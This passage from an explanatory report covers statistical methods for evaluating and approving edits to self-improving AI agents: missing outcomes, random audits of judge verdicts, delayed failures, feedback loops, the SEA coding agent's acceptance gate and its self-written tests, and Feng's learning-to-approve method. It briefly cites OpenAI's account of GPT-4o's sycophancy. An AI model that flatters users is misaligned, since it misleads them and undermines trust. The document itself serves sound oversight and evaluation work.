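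When outcomes are missing for unknown reasons, the owner can calculate the best and worst cases. If 200 of 1,000 outcomes are unknown and 480 of the other 800 are successes, the true success rate is between 48% and 68%. If an edited version has 500 known successes and 200 unknown outcomes out of 1,000, its rate is between 50% and 70%. The edit's effect could then be anything from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 22. Collecting more conversations with the same share missing would not narrow this range.

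Random auditing solves the problem but takes staff time. The owner picks conversations at random, with known probabilities, and has staff establish what really happened. Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 conversations, and staff check 100 of the 1,000 at random. The judge had accepted 70 of those 100, but staff find that the agent solved 60. The judge's acceptance rate therefore overstates the agent's success rate by about ten points, and the corrected estimate is 60%. If the staff and the judge disagreed on 20 of the 100, the margin of error is about nine points either way.

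The staff can check some kinds of conversation more often than others, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection. If they check half of the unclear cases and one in 20 of the rest, each checked unclear case counts twice and each of the other checked cases counts 20 times. Ameur and colleagues show that the resulting weighted estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the owner controls the sampling. In their partly simulated comparison of four agents, the usual correction with fixed error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

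They also give a version for owners who check the results after every task. Like PACE, it uses an e-process. In 200 simulated runs of up to 3,000 tasks, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after each task contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. The e-process intervals were wider, but did so in 99.5%. This guarantee requires independently drawn tasks and a frozen agent, so the owner has to start a new estimate after adopting an edit.

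A judge reduces auditing only modestly. When Li simulated audits of 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by 5% on the coding problems, where the projects' tests supplied the true outcomes, and by 13% on web-browsing tasks labelled by experts. At those rates, the staff would still have to check about 75% to 90% as many conversations as without a judge.

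### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Some failures take time to appear. A customer may thank the agent for arranging a refund and complain a month later that the money never came. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

If successes show up quickly and failures slowly, a new version looks better than an old one because its failures have had less time to appear. The owner can avoid this by comparing conversations of the same age, with the frozen copy and the edited agent serving customers during the same weeks. The decision then has to wait until those outcomes are known. If outcomes take four weeks, an agent that makes one edit a week would have made four more before the results of the first arrived.

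A conservative bandit can stay within its loss limit despite the delay by counting every trial as a failure until its result arrives, but it learns more slowly. In the earlier example, the default prompt is known to solve 50% of tasks, the new prompt solves 60%, and the owner accepts up to 10% fewer successes than the default would produce. With immediate results, the algorithm settled on the new prompt after about 425 conversations. With a four-week delay, it can try the new prompt in only one of every ten conversations until the first results arrive. At 1,000 conversations a week, that means 400 trials in the first 4,000 conversations.

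The shop could instead use a quick signal, such as whether the customer writes again within two days, as a proxy for the final outcome. The frozen agent's older conversations, whose final outcomes are known, would show how closely the signal agrees with the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits how far the edited agent can depart from the frozen one before that evidence stops supporting a guarantee.

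### Agents that change their own data

Most guarantees for learning systems assume that the tasks don't depend on what the system does. But an agent that gives generous refunds may attract more refund requests, and if it learns from those requests, it may become even more generous. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* uses performative prediction, a 2020 theory of systems whose decisions change the data they later learn from.

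Suppose the support agent sets its goodwill credit each month to the average amount customers asked for in the previous month. Customers ask for £10 if the shop gives nothing, and for 50p more for every pound it gives. Starting from zero, the credit rises to £10, then £15, then £17.50, and eventually settles at £20. If customers instead asked for an extra £1.20 per pound given, the credit would rise to £10, then £22, then £36.40, and keep growing.

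The general theorem guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable value if the data's response per unit of change in the system, ε, is less than γ/β, where γ and β measure the minimum curvature and the smoothness of the loss the system minimises. In the refund example, with squared error as the loss, this ratio is 1, so ε = 0.5 leads to a stable value and ε = 1.2 does not. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the stable value is a good one. At £20, the agent matches what customers ask for, but the shop pays £20 each time when it used to pay nothing.

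The paper applies this idea to a self-editing coding agent called SEA. SEA's acceptance gate runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts ε times the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, to allow for how the edit may change later tasks. If the lower bound is two points, the distance is five points and ε is 0.5, the result is −0.5 points, so the gate would reject the edit unless the owner tolerates a small loss. The owner has to choose ε, because the paper offers no method with its own guarantee for estimating it during use.

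SEA also writes some of its own tests. It handles a reported software bug as follows:

1. A model reads the bug report and writes short scripts that check for the correct behaviour.
2. SEA keeps a script only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A script that already passes has not captured the bug.
3. The agent tries repairs and scores each by the share of these scripts that now pass. The score can drop to zero if a check that used to pass now fails.
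4. The benchmark's hidden tests grade the finished repair once, at the end.

Describing a bug in code is usually easier than fixing it, so a model may write useful tests for problems it struggles to solve. The agent cannot access the hidden tests, which are protected like the evaluator in an earlier section. The agent's own tests can still accept a bad repair or reject a good one, so SEA calls a repair that passes them "promising" rather than "resolved".

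On 52 software problems, SEA's full set of mechanisms raised the number solved by one to six for each of the five models tested. For two of the models, the baseline was the same scaffolding with its learning mechanisms switched off. Of these, GLM 5.2 solved 28 problems, up from 24, and GPT-5.5 solved 34, up from 29.

These runs did not use the statistical gate because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for all the other scheduled parts together. The results therefore show what the search and the self-written tests can do, but they are not evidence that the gate prevents harmful edits.

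The gains are uncertain because every figure in the comparison comes from a single run. A separate run with only the gate switched on solved 36 problems, more than the full system. But the gate accepted no edits, so the agent was in effect the same one that solved 29 in the control run. That difference of seven problems is larger than the gain credited to the full system.

Each statistical tool in SEA has a published proof for its original setting, but whether the guarantees still hold when the agent influences its own tasks and tests is, in the paper's words, an "open conjecture". If a proof's assumptions fail, the guarantee may still hold, but the proof no longer shows that it does. The condition for repeated retraining to stabilize may also fail for systems as complex as language models.

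### Approving updates while tasks change

The approval policies for medical software described earlier relied on a stable ranking of versions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) makes the weaker assumption that the average loss of any version can rise by at most a known amount V from one period to the next. These changes may depend on the system's own earlier decisions, so the assumption allows feedback loops as long as they don't raise any version's average loss by more than V per period.

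The system can also abstain, at a fixed cost c. For the support agent, abstaining could mean passing a customer to a member of staff. The method, called learning to approve, runs several approval strategies side by side. One always abstains, another adopts each update immediately, and others require different amounts of evidence. Each period has these steps:

1. The developer proposes an update.
2. Each strategy decides how much weight to give to each version and to abstaining.
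3. The method combines these decisions, giving more influence to strategies that have done well so far.
4. The developer obtains correct outcomes for a random sample of new cases.
5. The method multiplies each strategy's influence by e^(−λ × loss) and rescales the total to 1. The learning rate λ controls how quickly influence shifts.

With λ = 1.6, the average in Feng's simulations, if two strategies start with equal influence and one loses 0.1 per period while the other loses 0.3, the first has about 25 times as much influence as the second after ten periods.

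Feng proves that the average loss over all periods stays below the abstention cost, c, plus a margin, whatever updates the developer proposes. The margin can be as large as c itself. With ten strategies, 50 periods and a c of 0.15, the lowest limit on average loss from the standard theory is 0.30. Feng's theorem can guarantee the same limit with a learning rate almost three times as high, which lets the method adopt good updates sooner.

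The guarantee here is relative to the cost of abstaining, c, which may be quite different from the frozen system's loss. In the simulations, Feng set c to the initial model's loss and allowed an average loss up to 60% higher. For a support agent that initially fails 40% of its tasks, the same settings would allow an average loss of 0.64, equivalent to failing 64% of them.

The method did much better than this in practice. In four simulations, some with changing data and some with stable data, a version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies. It abstained more when frequent changes made new versions unreliable, and less when the data were stable.

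Feng also tested the method on predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from 2009 to 2019. An unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Adopting every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and learning to approve came close, at about 0.08. Another test was to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text, using reviews from 2008 to 2018. An unchanged model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The best strategy was to test each update before approving it, and learning to approve did almost as well.

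A shop using this method would have to find out what happened in a random sample of conversations before each new period began. If outcomes take four weeks to become clear, each period has to last at least four weeks. The shop would also need a believable value for V, because the limit on average loss is not guaranteed if an abrupt change makes the agent's versions do worse by more than V.
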